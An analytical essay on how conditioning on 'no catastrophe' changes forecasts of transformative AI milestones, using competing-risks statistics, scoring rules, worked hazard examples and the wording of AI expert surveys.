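# Conditioning on no catastrophe when forecasting transformative AI milestones

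## Why some AI forecasts can be checked only if civilization survives

Forecasts about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy and society, usually give a probability for a dated question, such as "Will a developer announce human-level AI by the end of 2035?" Someone later has to check what happened and record the answer. A nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI system out of control could end the research before it reaches its goal, or leave nobody to record the result. Conditioning on no catastrophe means giving the probability on the assumption that no such disaster happens. This assumption can raise or lower the probability, and question writers often leave it unstated.

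*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a real question much like the example. It is on Metaculus, a website where members of the public post probabilities and build a track record. The question opened in August 2020 and may stay open until December 2199. By early December 2026, about 1,900 people had answered it, and Metaculus put their combined estimate at 15 April 2030.

### Four histories of one question

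Suppose the question about 2035 opens today. Four kinds of history could follow.

- Safe arrival: a developer announces a system that meets the criteria, life goes on, and the answer is Yes.
- No arrival: 2035 ends without such a system, life goes on, and the answer is No.
- Interruption: a war or a pandemic wrecks the laboratories, chip factories or power grids in, say, 2031, before any system meets the criteria. The literal answer is No, for a reason that has little to do with how hard human-level AI is to build.
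- Fatal arrival: a developer builds the system in 2032, and it causes a catastrophe before anyone has settled the question. The literal answer is Yes, and nobody records it.

A catastrophe could prevent human-level AI from being developed, or human-level AI could arrive and cause the catastrophe. If either catastrophe is severe enough, nobody will be left to check the forecast. The two possibilities still affect the forecast in opposite ways, because the first lowers the probability that human-level AI arrives and the second adds to it.

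An AI catastrophe can prevent a forecast from being checked if it happens after the milestone is reached but before the question is resolved, and that gap may be long. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the Metaculus question, which include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, where human judges hold a conversation and try hard to tell the machine from a person. People have to organize and judge this test, so a system that caused a catastrophe in its first week might never be tested. If the catastrophe came three years after a successful test, the question would already have resolved Yes.

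### Questions, platforms and markets

A forecasting question comes with written rules for deciding the answer. Resolution is the official decision on that answer, after which forecasters receive their scores or traders their money. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, and Metaculus has sole discretion over the final decision in its competitions. A yes-or-no question there can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Administrators choose Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but one of the question's key assumptions has failed. Forecasters receive no score on Ambiguous or Annulled questions.

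Many of the assumptions behind a forecasting question never appear in its text. For example, a question may assume that a data source will keep its method or that an organization will go on publishing. Metaculus advises writers to say what happens if such an assumption fails. Its questions also assume that Metaculus itself will still exist, which is easy to overlook.

Some question writers state the survival condition explicitly. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves "N/A", Manifold's form of annulment, if humanity is extinct. If civilization has collapsed or the data are missing, it resolves N/A or Manifold's staff use their judgment. Nobody would be left to apply the extinction clause, but forecasters can know from it in advance which futures to exclude when they answer. Automating resolution would not change much, because the software would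 still need power and published news, and dead forecasters could not benefit from their scores.

The forecasting platform Metaculus collects probabilities directly, combines them using a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each person. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if the answer is Yes, and observers read a price of 60 cents as a probability of roughly 60%. Manifold runs such markets mostly in play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. A catastrophe would therefore prevent platforms from scoring forecasters and markets from paying traders.

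### Conditional probability as a count of cases

The example below uses 100 equally likely histories for the 2035 question. Its numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not anyone's estimates. Every interruption in the example is severe enough to prevent resolution.

| History | Cases | Milestone reached? | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| No arrival | 32 | No | No |
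| Interruption | 4 | No | None |
| Fatal arrival | 16 | Yes | None |

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B cases in which A is also true, or P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If civilization survives in 80 of 100 equally likely cases, and the milestone arrives in 48 of those 80, the probability of the milestone given survival is 48/80, or 60%. If the milestone arrives in 64 of all 100 cases, its unconditional probability is 64%. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on what the forecast is for.

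If there were instead 16 interruptions and 4 fatal arrivals, the conditional probability would still be 60%, but the probability over all cases would fall to 52%. Survivors could not tell the two situations apart from their records, because the records come only from the 80 cases that are the same in both.

Forecasting platforms can already ask for conditional probabilities. Metaculus does this with what it calls a conditional pair. In its example, forecasters estimate the chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today, and the chance if it does not. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the second forecast and scores the first tomorrow as usual. A plain question about human-level AI works in much the same way when a catastrophe would prevent it from being resolved. Forecasters receive scores only if civilization survives, as though the question had included that condition.

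### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why that number should not simply be the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes Yes is 80% likely and reports 80% earns 0.8 points with probability 0.8 and 0.2 points with probability 0.2, or 0.68 on average. Reporting 100% would earn the same forecaster 0.8 on average, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

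A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines such rules in terms of S(P, Q), the expected penalty for reporting P when the truth follows Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Forecasters can therefore minimize the penalty they expect by reporting what they believe, and under a strictly proper rule any other report does worse.

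Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. Let p be the reported probability of Yes, and let y be 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The Brier score is (p − y)², and the logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the Good Judgment Open tournament uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one. The same forecaster, who believes 80%, can expect these penalties:

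| Reported probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | 0.526 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 100% | 0.200 | infinite |

Forecasters get the best expected score in both columns by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score, if q is the forecaster's real belief and p is the reported probability, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when p = q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that a report that differs from the real belief by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty.

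The logarithmic score gives forecasters a weak incentive to report what they believe. Metaculus rescales the score so that higher is better and a forecast of 50% earns zero. A report of 80% then earns 68 points if the answer is Yes and loses 132 if it is No, while a report of 90% earns 85 or loses 232. Someone who believes 80% therefore expects about 28 points from reporting 80% and between 21 and 22 from reporting 90%.

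The algebra assumes that the forecaster is scored whatever happens. It weights each penalty by the forecaster's belief in that outcome, and those weights must cover every case. But 20 of the 100 cases above produce no score, so a forecaster who believes 64% would do best by reporting 60%.

### Grades of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers events that differ a great deal in what they stop.

| Grade | AI progress | Resolution | Payment |
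|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Human research ends; AI systems might continue it | Nobody is left to decide | Nobody is left to collect |
| Collapse of institutions | Stops for decades or for good | Probably never happens, though people are alive | The platform is gone and money may be worthless |
| Disruption that delays research | Slows by months or years | Goes ahead, perhaps late | Goes ahead, perhaps in weakened money |

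Extinction seems the easiest of these to define, but the wording still matters. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves No if even one human is alive on 1 January 2030. A world with a few hundred scattered survivors would count as No, but presumably no one would be running Manifold to resolve the question.

Some researchers therefore use a category that also includes the worst collapses. A comment from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of long-range forecasting, defines existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, quotes the threshold as yearly world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million, lasting at least a million years and beginning before 2100. World output is now around a hundred times that figure. A war that killed half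 of humanity and closed every AI laboratory for forty years would not meet this definition if people eventually rebuilt, but it would still prevent forecasters from resolving a question about 2035 on time.

Milder disruptions cause a different problem because forecasting questions can still be resolved after them. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is the standard example. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips and predicts that an invasion would stop most of its operations at least temporarily. This could delay AI research by years. Metaculus would probably keep running, and its administrators would resolve the question No at the end of 2035 and score every forecaster. Forecasters therefore have to include the chance of such a disruption in their estimates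 unless the question's wording explicitly excludes it.

A market on nuclear war might also resolve correctly but pay the winner in a currency that had lost much of its value. An Australian commenter on the same post thought Australia's government was more likely than nearly any other to keep functioning after such a war. The commenter had considered betting on one but held back because most markets pay in US dollars.

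### Meaning, inference and reward

Most errors about conditioning on no catastrophe come from confusing three issues: what a question means, what forecasters can infer from having survived so far, and what they are rewarded for.

Forecasts of human extinction reached a very wide audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that a researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views and that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In October 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave an estimate of 1% for the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.

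The questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) series assume, unless they indicate otherwise, that AGI does not cause extinction. The question about extinction must surely be an exception, since it would otherwise cover only extinction from other causes, but a hasty forecaster could miss that. The assumption is not a prediction that humanity will survive. The staff member who announced the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* put the chance of doom at around 60%, but still thought the surviving worlds were worth planning for.

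Whether humanity's survival is evidence of low extinction risk is a separate question from how forecasts are scored. Forecasters may take the fact that humanity has never gone extinct as a sign that the risk is low, but anyone able to look back will find a history without extinction, however high the risk was. Researchers disagree about whether this should change risk estimates. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* quotes researchers who want to correct for the effect, but argues that it is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks".

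Whether civilization survives affects what forecasters stand to gain or lose. Metaculus plans to resolve the extinction question in January 2036. If the true answer is Yes, nobody will be there to resolve it, and the people who answered 1% will never be penalized for the mistake. Many of them may honestly believe their answer, but we cannot tell from the number alone, or from more forecasters giving the same answer.

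Someone can take a firm view on one of these issues and leave the others open. For example, the LessWrong post argues that bettors should price a bet differently if extinction would cancel it, whether or not the argument about survivors' evidence is sound. But it then calls this pricing effect an "anthropic bias", which could lead readers to confuse it with the argument about survivors' evidence.

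Simply misreading what a forecast means can cause errors just as serious. In the example of the 100 histories, human-level AI has a 64% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but a platform might publish 60%, the figure for worlds that survive. A reader may multiply that by civilization's 80% chance of surviving and take the result, 48%, as the chance that human-level AI arrives. That is the chance that the AI arrives and civilization survives, and it leaves out the 16 histories in which the AI arrives and causes the catastrophe.

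## Deciding which probability to ask for

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik gave a roughly 75% chance that humans will produce human-level AI within about 300 years, "conditional on no major disasters" such as global nuclear war or a lasting economic collapse. He might have been imagining a world where such disasters cannot happen, or excluding only the futures in which one comes before the AI, or excluding all the futures in which one happens at any point in the 300 years. Each reading gives a different probability, and none gives the unconditional probability that humans will produce human-level AI in that time.

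Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem. A patient who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer, so researchers studying prostate cancer deaths have to decide how to count the deaths from heart disease. Statisticians call a death from heart disease a competing event, meaning one that makes the event of interest impossible, and they call the study of such events competing risks. In an AI forecast, the milestone is the event of interest and a catastrophe is the competing event.

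### Four definitions

Here, a catastrophe is an event that permanently ends AI research and leaves nobody to resolve the question. Let M be the date when the milestone arrives, C the date of the first catastrophe from any cause, and t the date when the question is due to resolve. If a catastrophe comes first, the milestone never arrives.

- The unconditional probability is P(M ≤ t). It is the share of all histories in which the milestone arrives by the deadline, and a history that a catastrophe cuts short counts as a failure.
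- The catastrophe-removed probability is P(M⁰ ≤ t), where M⁰ is the date when the milestone would arrive if no catastrophe could interrupt the research.
- The probability given no catastrophe before the milestone is P(M ≤ t) / (1 − P(C ≤ t and C < M)). It leaves out histories in which a catastrophe beats the milestone by the deadline, but keeps those in which AI arrives and then causes one.
- The survival-conditioned probability is P(M ≤ t and C > t) / P(C > t). It leaves out every history with a catastrophe by the deadline, whether AI came first or not.

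Statisticians have several names for each of these. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) lists "crude risk" and "cause-specific cumulative incidence" for the unconditional probability, and "net risk" for the catastrophe-removed one. *Kaplan-Meier, marginal or conditional probability curves* (Pepe and Mori, 1993) discusses estimators of the probability given no competing event.

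Knowing which event came first is not enough to calculate the survival-conditioned probability, because a catastrophe can still follow the milestone. Young and colleagues call this a semi-competing setting. In their example, a patient diagnosed with prostate cancer can still die of something else later.

### A worked example

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the milestone has a constant hazard of 5% a year and that background catastrophes, such as wars and pandemics, have an independent constant hazard of 1% a year. The deadline is 20 years away. When the milestone arrives, there is a 20% chance that the AI promptly causes a catastrophe. If it does not, the background hazard stays at 1% a year.

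Here λ is the milestone hazard, μ is the background hazard and q is the 20%. The chance that neither event has happened by year s is e^(−(λ+μ)s). The milestone can arrive in the short interval ds after s only if neither event has happened yet, so its chance of arriving in that interval is λe^(−(λ+μ)s) ds. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) gives the general formula for the cumulative incidence, which adds up these chances from now until the deadline t. With constant hazards the sum is λ/(λ+μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)), which is 5/6 × (1 − e^(−1.2)), or 58.2%.

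The same method sorts 10,000 histories into five groups:

| What happens within 20 years | Histories |
|---|---|
| The milestone arrives and civilization survives | 4,140 |
| The milestone arrives safely, and an unrelated catastrophe follows | 518 |
| The milestone arrives and the AI promptly causes a catastrophe | 1,165 |
| A background catastrophe comes before the milestone | 1,165 |
| Neither happens | 3,012 |

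The milestone arrives in 5,823 of the 10,000 histories (the first three rows), so its unconditional probability is 58.2%. Excluding the 1,165 histories in which a background catastrophe came first gives 5,823 out of 8,835, or 65.9%. Conditioning on survival leaves only the 4,140 histories with the milestone and no catastrophe and the 3,012 with neither, which gives 4,140 out of 7,152, or 57.9%.

The catastrophe-removed probability is 1 − e^(−λt), or 63.2%. The table alone doesn't determine it, because it also depends on what would have happened in the histories that a catastrophe interrupted.

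| Probability | After 20 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 58.2% | 15.3 years |
| Catastrophe-removed | 63.2% | 13.9 years |
| Given no catastrophe before the milestone | 65.9% | 13.1 years |
| Survival-conditioned | 57.9% | 16.2 years |

The catastrophe-removed median is ln 2 / λ, or 13.9 years. The unconditional median is later, at 15.3 years, because one history in six never reaches the milestone. The unconditional probability of reaching it therefore levels off at 83.3%.

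The unconditional figure also leaves 41.8% for "no milestone", which consists of a 30.1% chance that neither event happens and an 11.6% chance that a catastrophe comes first. The 41.8% can be misread as the chance that life goes on without the AI. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains that, in patient studies, the corresponding remainder includes people who died of something else.

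Raising q from 20% to 50% lowers the survival-conditioned probability from 57.9% to 46.2%. The other three probabilities stay the same because they count an arrival regardless of what the AI does afterward.

### What removing catastrophe assumes

The idea of removing one risk is much older than AI. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli asked how many more people would reach each age if inoculation abolished smallpox. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) reproduces his tables. Of 1,300 newborns, 598 lived to 20, and Bernoulli calculated that about 678 would have reached that age without smallpox. Nobody could observe how long the smallpox victims would otherwise have lived, so he had to assume they would have faced the same other risks as everyone else.

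AI forecasters have to make a similar assumption about the 1,165 interrupted histories. If the two risks are independent, about 43% of those histories would have reached the milestone by year 20, and adding them to the 5,823 gives 63.2%. But wars might break out mainly when rival states are close to a decisive AI system, in which case most of the interrupted histories would soon have reached the milestone. Or wars might break out mainly in chaotic worlds where research had already stalled.

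The catastrophe-removed probability would be 58.2% if none of the interrupted histories would have succeeded and 69.9% if all of them would have. Birnbaum gives the general form of these limits and credits them to Arthur Peterson. They hold however the risks are related, so assuming independence in this example causes an error of at most about seven percentage points. The range between the limits grows with the chance that a catastrophe comes first.

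Even perfect data on how often each event comes first, and when, would not show whether the risks are independent. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that a model with independent risks can always reproduce such data exactly, even if the real risks are closely related, so a good fit is no evidence of independence. This is possible because each record ends with the first event, so a researcher can change the unseen date of the other event without contradicting the data.

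The resulting error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, an animal exposed to only one of two diseases would have a 37% chance of reaching age 10, in arbitrary units. A researcher who recorded deaths from both diseases and assumed independence would calculate that chance as 14%.

Medical researchers can sometimes get around Tsiatis's result by using regressors, meaning further measurements on each subject. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which this works. The method requires many subjects who differ from one another, but AI forecasters have only one civilization to observe, and so far neither event has happened to it.

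For AI, the answer could also depend on how the catastrophes are eliminated. Young and colleagues define the net risk as the one that would have been observed if researchers had "somehow eliminated competing events". A treaty that prevented a war between great powers might also slow their race to build AI, while stockpiling vaccines would probably not affect the race. Putter and colleagues think it may be reasonable in an industrial setting to assume that removing one cause of failure leaves the others unchanged, but that this will rarely be true of people.

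Adding catastrophe-removed figures together also gives misleading totals. Putter and colleagues used records of 329 men with HIV to estimate which came first, AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus. When they treated each event as though the other merely ended observation, the estimates after 13 years were 56.7% and 49.6%, which add up to more than 100%. The cumulative incidences were 40.8% and 37.5%. In the AI example, the catastrophe-removed chance of the milestone is 63.2% and the matching figure for a background catastrophe is 18.1%. These add up to 81.3%, but the chance that at least one of the events happens is only 69.9%.

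Andersen and Keiding (2010), in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models*, object to both kinds of probability on principle. The catastrophe-removed probability breaks their rule "Stick to this world", and the survival-conditioned probability breaks their rule "Do not condition on the future". A blog summary of their paper suggests a softer test, that analysts should mainly avoid quantities they cannot convert into something easy to interpret. This test suits forecasting better. A platform that can score only surviving forecasters will tend to collect survival-conditioned answers whether or not anyone approves, and these answers do little harm if readers know what they are and can convert them.

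### Asking which event comes first

The condition "given no catastrophe before the milestone" does more than set disasters aside. In the example, it gives a probability of 65.9%, higher than the 63.2% chance in a world without catastrophes.

The condition discards histories in which a catastrophe came before the milestone, and AI progress was slow in a disproportionate share of those. Only 43% of them would have reached the milestone by year 20 if the research had continued, so leaving them out raises the overall share that reaches it by then. A runner's average time in the races she won is usually better than her average over all her races for the same reason.

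The LessWrong post *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* gives an example with a much larger effect. Alice, a forecaster, has a median of 50 years until AGI when she ignores the possibility that civilization collapses, but 33 years when she conditions on no nuclear war happening first. Both numbers follow from constant hazard rates if the median time to nuclear war, considered alone, is 100 years.

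Alice's condition is slightly stricter than the one behind the 65.9%. It keeps only the futures in which AGI eventually comes before a catastrophe. The condition behind the 65.9% also keeps futures in which neither event has happened by year 20, including some in which a catastrophe comes first in year 30. Under Alice's condition, the 20-year example would give a probability of 69.9% and a median of 11.6 years. A question writer who wants one of these versions has to say whether "before the milestone" includes catastrophes after the deadline.

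The post proposes a different question, in which the forecaster samples possible futures. If one ends in, say, nuclear war in year 12, the forecaster replaces it with a future in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe has happened by year 12, and continues from there, replacing it again if another catastrophe happens. With the hazards above, this gives 63.2%, the same as removing catastrophes.

The two probabilities can differ if the risks are related. A future still at peace in year 12 may be further from AGI than the one that the war cut short. But the forecaster can answer the post's question from beliefs about the real world, without imagining how history would go if war were impossible. This advantage largely meets the demand to stick to the real world.

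The condition about which event comes first also gives odd results over long periods. Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues (2018), in *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks*, advise reading the conditional probability together with the cumulative incidence, and medical data show why. Allignol's software for estimating the conditional probability includes an example of 241 patients with monoclonal gammopathy, a blood disorder, of whom 59 had the event of interest and 130 died first. Among patients aged 64 or over, the conditional probability still reached 100% after about 24 years, when the last patient at risk died, because the calculation then included only patients who had already had the event of interest.

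An AI forecast that leaves out every history in which a catastrophe came first would also make the milestone certain in the long run, if one or the other is bound to happen eventually. This is true even if the milestone's hazard rate is tiny and the catastrophe's is large.

### Survival as evidence

If a machine guaranteed civilization's survival for 20 years without affecting AI research, the chance of reaching the milestone by year 20 would be the catastrophe-removed 63.2%. The machine would prevent the wars and pandemics and disarm any dangerous AI system as soon as it appeared.

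Now suppose there is no such machine, and we receive a message from year 20 saying only that civilization still exists. The chance that the milestone has arrived is then 57.9%. Civilization certainly survives in both cases, but only the message is evidence about what happened. AI would have destroyed civilization in a fifth of the histories in which the milestone arrived, so learning that civilization survived makes an arrival somewhat less likely.

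We can calculate this effect using odds. In a world without catastrophes, the odds of arrival are 63.2 to 36.8, or about 1.72 to 1. Civilization is 80% as likely to survive if the milestone arrives as if it does not, so conditioning on survival lowers the odds to 1.37 to 1, a probability of 57.9%. If AI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the odds would fall to 0.86 to 1, or 46.2%. The background hazard cancels out because wars and pandemics are just as likely to end civilization with AI as without it.

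Conditional forecasts often describe what an action would achieve. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give an example in which forecasters predict Covid-19 cases with and without social distancing. Policymakers can use the two forecasts to choose a policy because the policy affects the number of cases and nothing in the example affects both. Survival is different because the arrival of AI partly determines whether anyone survives, so we cannot use a forecast of when AI will arrive given that we survive as a forecast of when it would arrive if we made sure to survive.

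The message from year 20 would also be evidence about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two theories: AI is safe, or AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. The average risk is still 20%. The forecaster should lower the probability of the dangerous theory from 50% to 43% on hearing that civilization has survived. If the message adds that the milestone has arrived, the probability falls further, to 37.5%. If it adds that the milestone has not arrived, the probability returns to 50%, because survival is not evidence about the safety of a system nobody has built.

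Survival is weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress. If milestone hazards of 10% and 2% a year are equally likely, and the chance of a prompt AI catastrophe is again 20%, survival lowers the probability of the faster rate only from 50% to 47%. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the probability of the faster rate falls to 40%.

If the danger persists after the milestone, conditioning on survival also favours late arrivals. When an extra hazard of 2% a year for as long as the AI exists replaces the prompt 20% risk, the survival-conditioned probability is almost unchanged, at 57.8%. But among the surviving histories in which the AI arrived, the median arrival moves from 7.6 years to 8.5, because a later arrival leaves less time for harm before the deadline.

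### When the probabilities agree

All four probabilities are equal if there is no background risk and the milestone causes no catastrophe. If only the background risk is zero, the survival-conditioned probability stays at 57.9% in the example and the other three are 63.2%. If only the AI risk is zero, the survival-conditioned and catastrophe-removed probabilities are both 63.2%, provided the background risk is independent of the milestone and continues unchanged after it. A safe AI that ended wars and pandemics would instead raise the survival-conditioned probability to 65.9%, the same as the probability given no catastrophe before the milestone.

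Background catastrophes have little effect on the forecast over short periods. With a deadline five years away, the unconditional probability is 21.6%, the catastrophe-removed probability is 22.1%, and the no-catastrophe-before-the-milestone probability is 22.6%. A difference of one percentage point is probably smaller than most forecasters' uncertainty about the hazards. But the survival-conditioned probability is 18.5%, so question writers still need to consider whether the AI is dangerous, even when the deadline is near.

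Two of the figures can also be close by coincidence. In the 20-year example, the unconditional probability is 58.2% and the survival-conditioned one is 57.9%, because the interruptions lower the first by about as much as the danger from AI lowers the second. They would be equal if the AI risk were about 19%, and 12 percentage points apart if it were 50%.

Over Tomasik's 300 years, even a small background risk matters. Suppose his 75% is the catastrophe-removed probability, and the disasters he had in mind have an independent hazard of 0.1% a year and would permanently end AI research. The unconditional probability is then 67%, and the probability given no disaster before the AI is 78%. If the AI itself has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the survival-conditioned probability is 71%.

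## Wording the no-catastrophe condition

Surveys of AI experts have included an instruction to set disasters aside since at least 2011. The instruction has changed several times, and each version excludes different futures.

### Expert surveys since 2011

For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a conference that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Human-level meant able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of those present, and their median years were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to be very skeptical of the results.

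The word "halts" limits the condition to catastrophes that stop progress before human-level AI arrives. A catastrophe that the AI causes afterwards cannot halt the progress that led to it, so respondents had no reason to exclude futures in which the AI turns out to be lethal. The wording therefore doesn't specify the survival-conditioned probability. Respondents could have imagined a world without disasters, which gives the catastrophe-removed probability, or discarded the futures in which a disaster comes first. The first is easier, and most of them probably did that.

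The clause affects the 90% date most. A constant hazard of 1.66% a year gives a 90% chance of success after 139 years, the wait from 2011 to 2150. If there is also an independent 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe that permanently ends research, the unconditional probability of success levels off at 89%. The right answer to an unconditional 90% question would then be "never", which the poll allowed. The 50% date would be only about two years later.

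Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A major disruption can fall far short of a global catastrophe, so this clause excludes more bad futures and should make the dates earlier. But the milestone was also easier (most human professions, at the level of a typical human) and the respondents were different people, so we cannot tell how much of the 75-year change in the 90% date comes from the clause.

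"Continues" also has no end date. If science only has to continue until the AI arrives, a later AI catastrophe is irrelevant. If it has to continue throughout the period, the clause also excludes cases where the AI arrives and then causes a catastrophe, which moves the answer towards the survival-conditioned probability. Again, the catastrophe-removed probability seems the most natural reading.

The research group AI Impacts reused the sentence in its 2016 survey of AI researchers, with a stricter milestone called "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes the sentence in the questions about this milestone but not in those about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

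The two milestones are nearly the same, but researchers' forecasts for them differ by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they list the missing instruction as one possible reason.

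The instruction is unlikely to explain much of the gap. If the two questions describe the same event and differ only in the instruction, moving the median from 24 years to 93 would require, with constant hazards, a 2.9% chance each year of a disruption that permanently ended research. The odds of such a disruption by 2047 would be roughly even. Features of a question unrelated to disasters can have large effects. Respondents who gave a probability for fixed years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave a year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

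AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth round, run in 2024 with almost identical questions. At the end of October 2025, the results were still "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, still cited the 2047 figure from 2023. It omits the assumption of undisrupted science, which Grace and colleagues had stated in their abstract, and pairs the figure with Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of the milestone.

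### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on shorter-term questions. In spring 2026 it asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they will agree if that happens. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050.

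The published summary of this question has no clause about catastrophe. A war that permanently stops AI research therefore counts as AGI not arriving, as it would for an unconditional probability. But so does an AGI that kills the panelists before they can agree that it exists. In the 20-year example, the AI arrives in 58.2% of histories, but it arrives without promptly causing a catastrophe in only 46.6%. A question worded like this one would give the lower figure.

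Panelists gave the year 2050 on a separate condition, that the agreement happens. A forecaster who held both median views would give agreement a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, changed its condition within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". This excludes wars and pauses, and arguably tight budgets and ordinary caution, so it excludes more than catastrophes. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A blockade of Taiwan is not a deliberate slowdown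 of AI, so on a literal reading the November condition does not exclude it as a possible cause of delay.

It is hard to tell whether forecasters really included such a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes the group's "all-things-considered" forecasts for not mentioning a conflict. The post accepts that a model may leave out such shocks, but argues that forecasters should say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. The group has certainly thought about war. AI 2027, its best-known scenario, describes tabletop exercises in which Taiwan is sometimes invaded and a few games escalate to a third world war.

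The November condition is probably the right one to state for a forecast that ends in December 2027. Even a 3% annual chance of war would change the answer by only a few percentage points over 14 months. A pause could change it completely, and Lifland and colleagues call for one in the same post.

### The wordings side by side

| Source and milestone | Condition | Closest probability | Left open |
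|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom: human-level AI | "no global catastrophe halts progress" | Catastrophe-removed | How long a halt must last |
| Müller and Bostrom: most professions | "without major negative disruption" | Catastrophe-removed | How bad, until when, and whether a ban on AI alone disrupts science |
| AI Impacts: every task | The same sentence | Catastrophe-removed | The same |
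| AI Impacts: every occupation | None | Unconditional | Whether respondents thought about disasters at all |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | None, but a majority of the panel must agree | Unconditional, less the fatal arrivals | Who votes if the panel has ended |
| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*: several stages of AI | "as fast as is technically feasible" | Catastrophe-removed, with other obstacles removed too | Whether a shortage of money is an obstacle |
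| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | "no substantial deliberate slowdown" | Unconditional as regards disasters | Whether the forecasters counted wars |

None of the conditions has a number for severity, and the choice of number can greatly change the share of futures excluded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has estimates from the same panel for two thresholds. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 5% chance if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. Deaths and damage are also imperfect measures here, because a $100 billion loss would leave the laboratories open, while a war over Taiwan could close many of them and kill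 far fewer than 10% of people.

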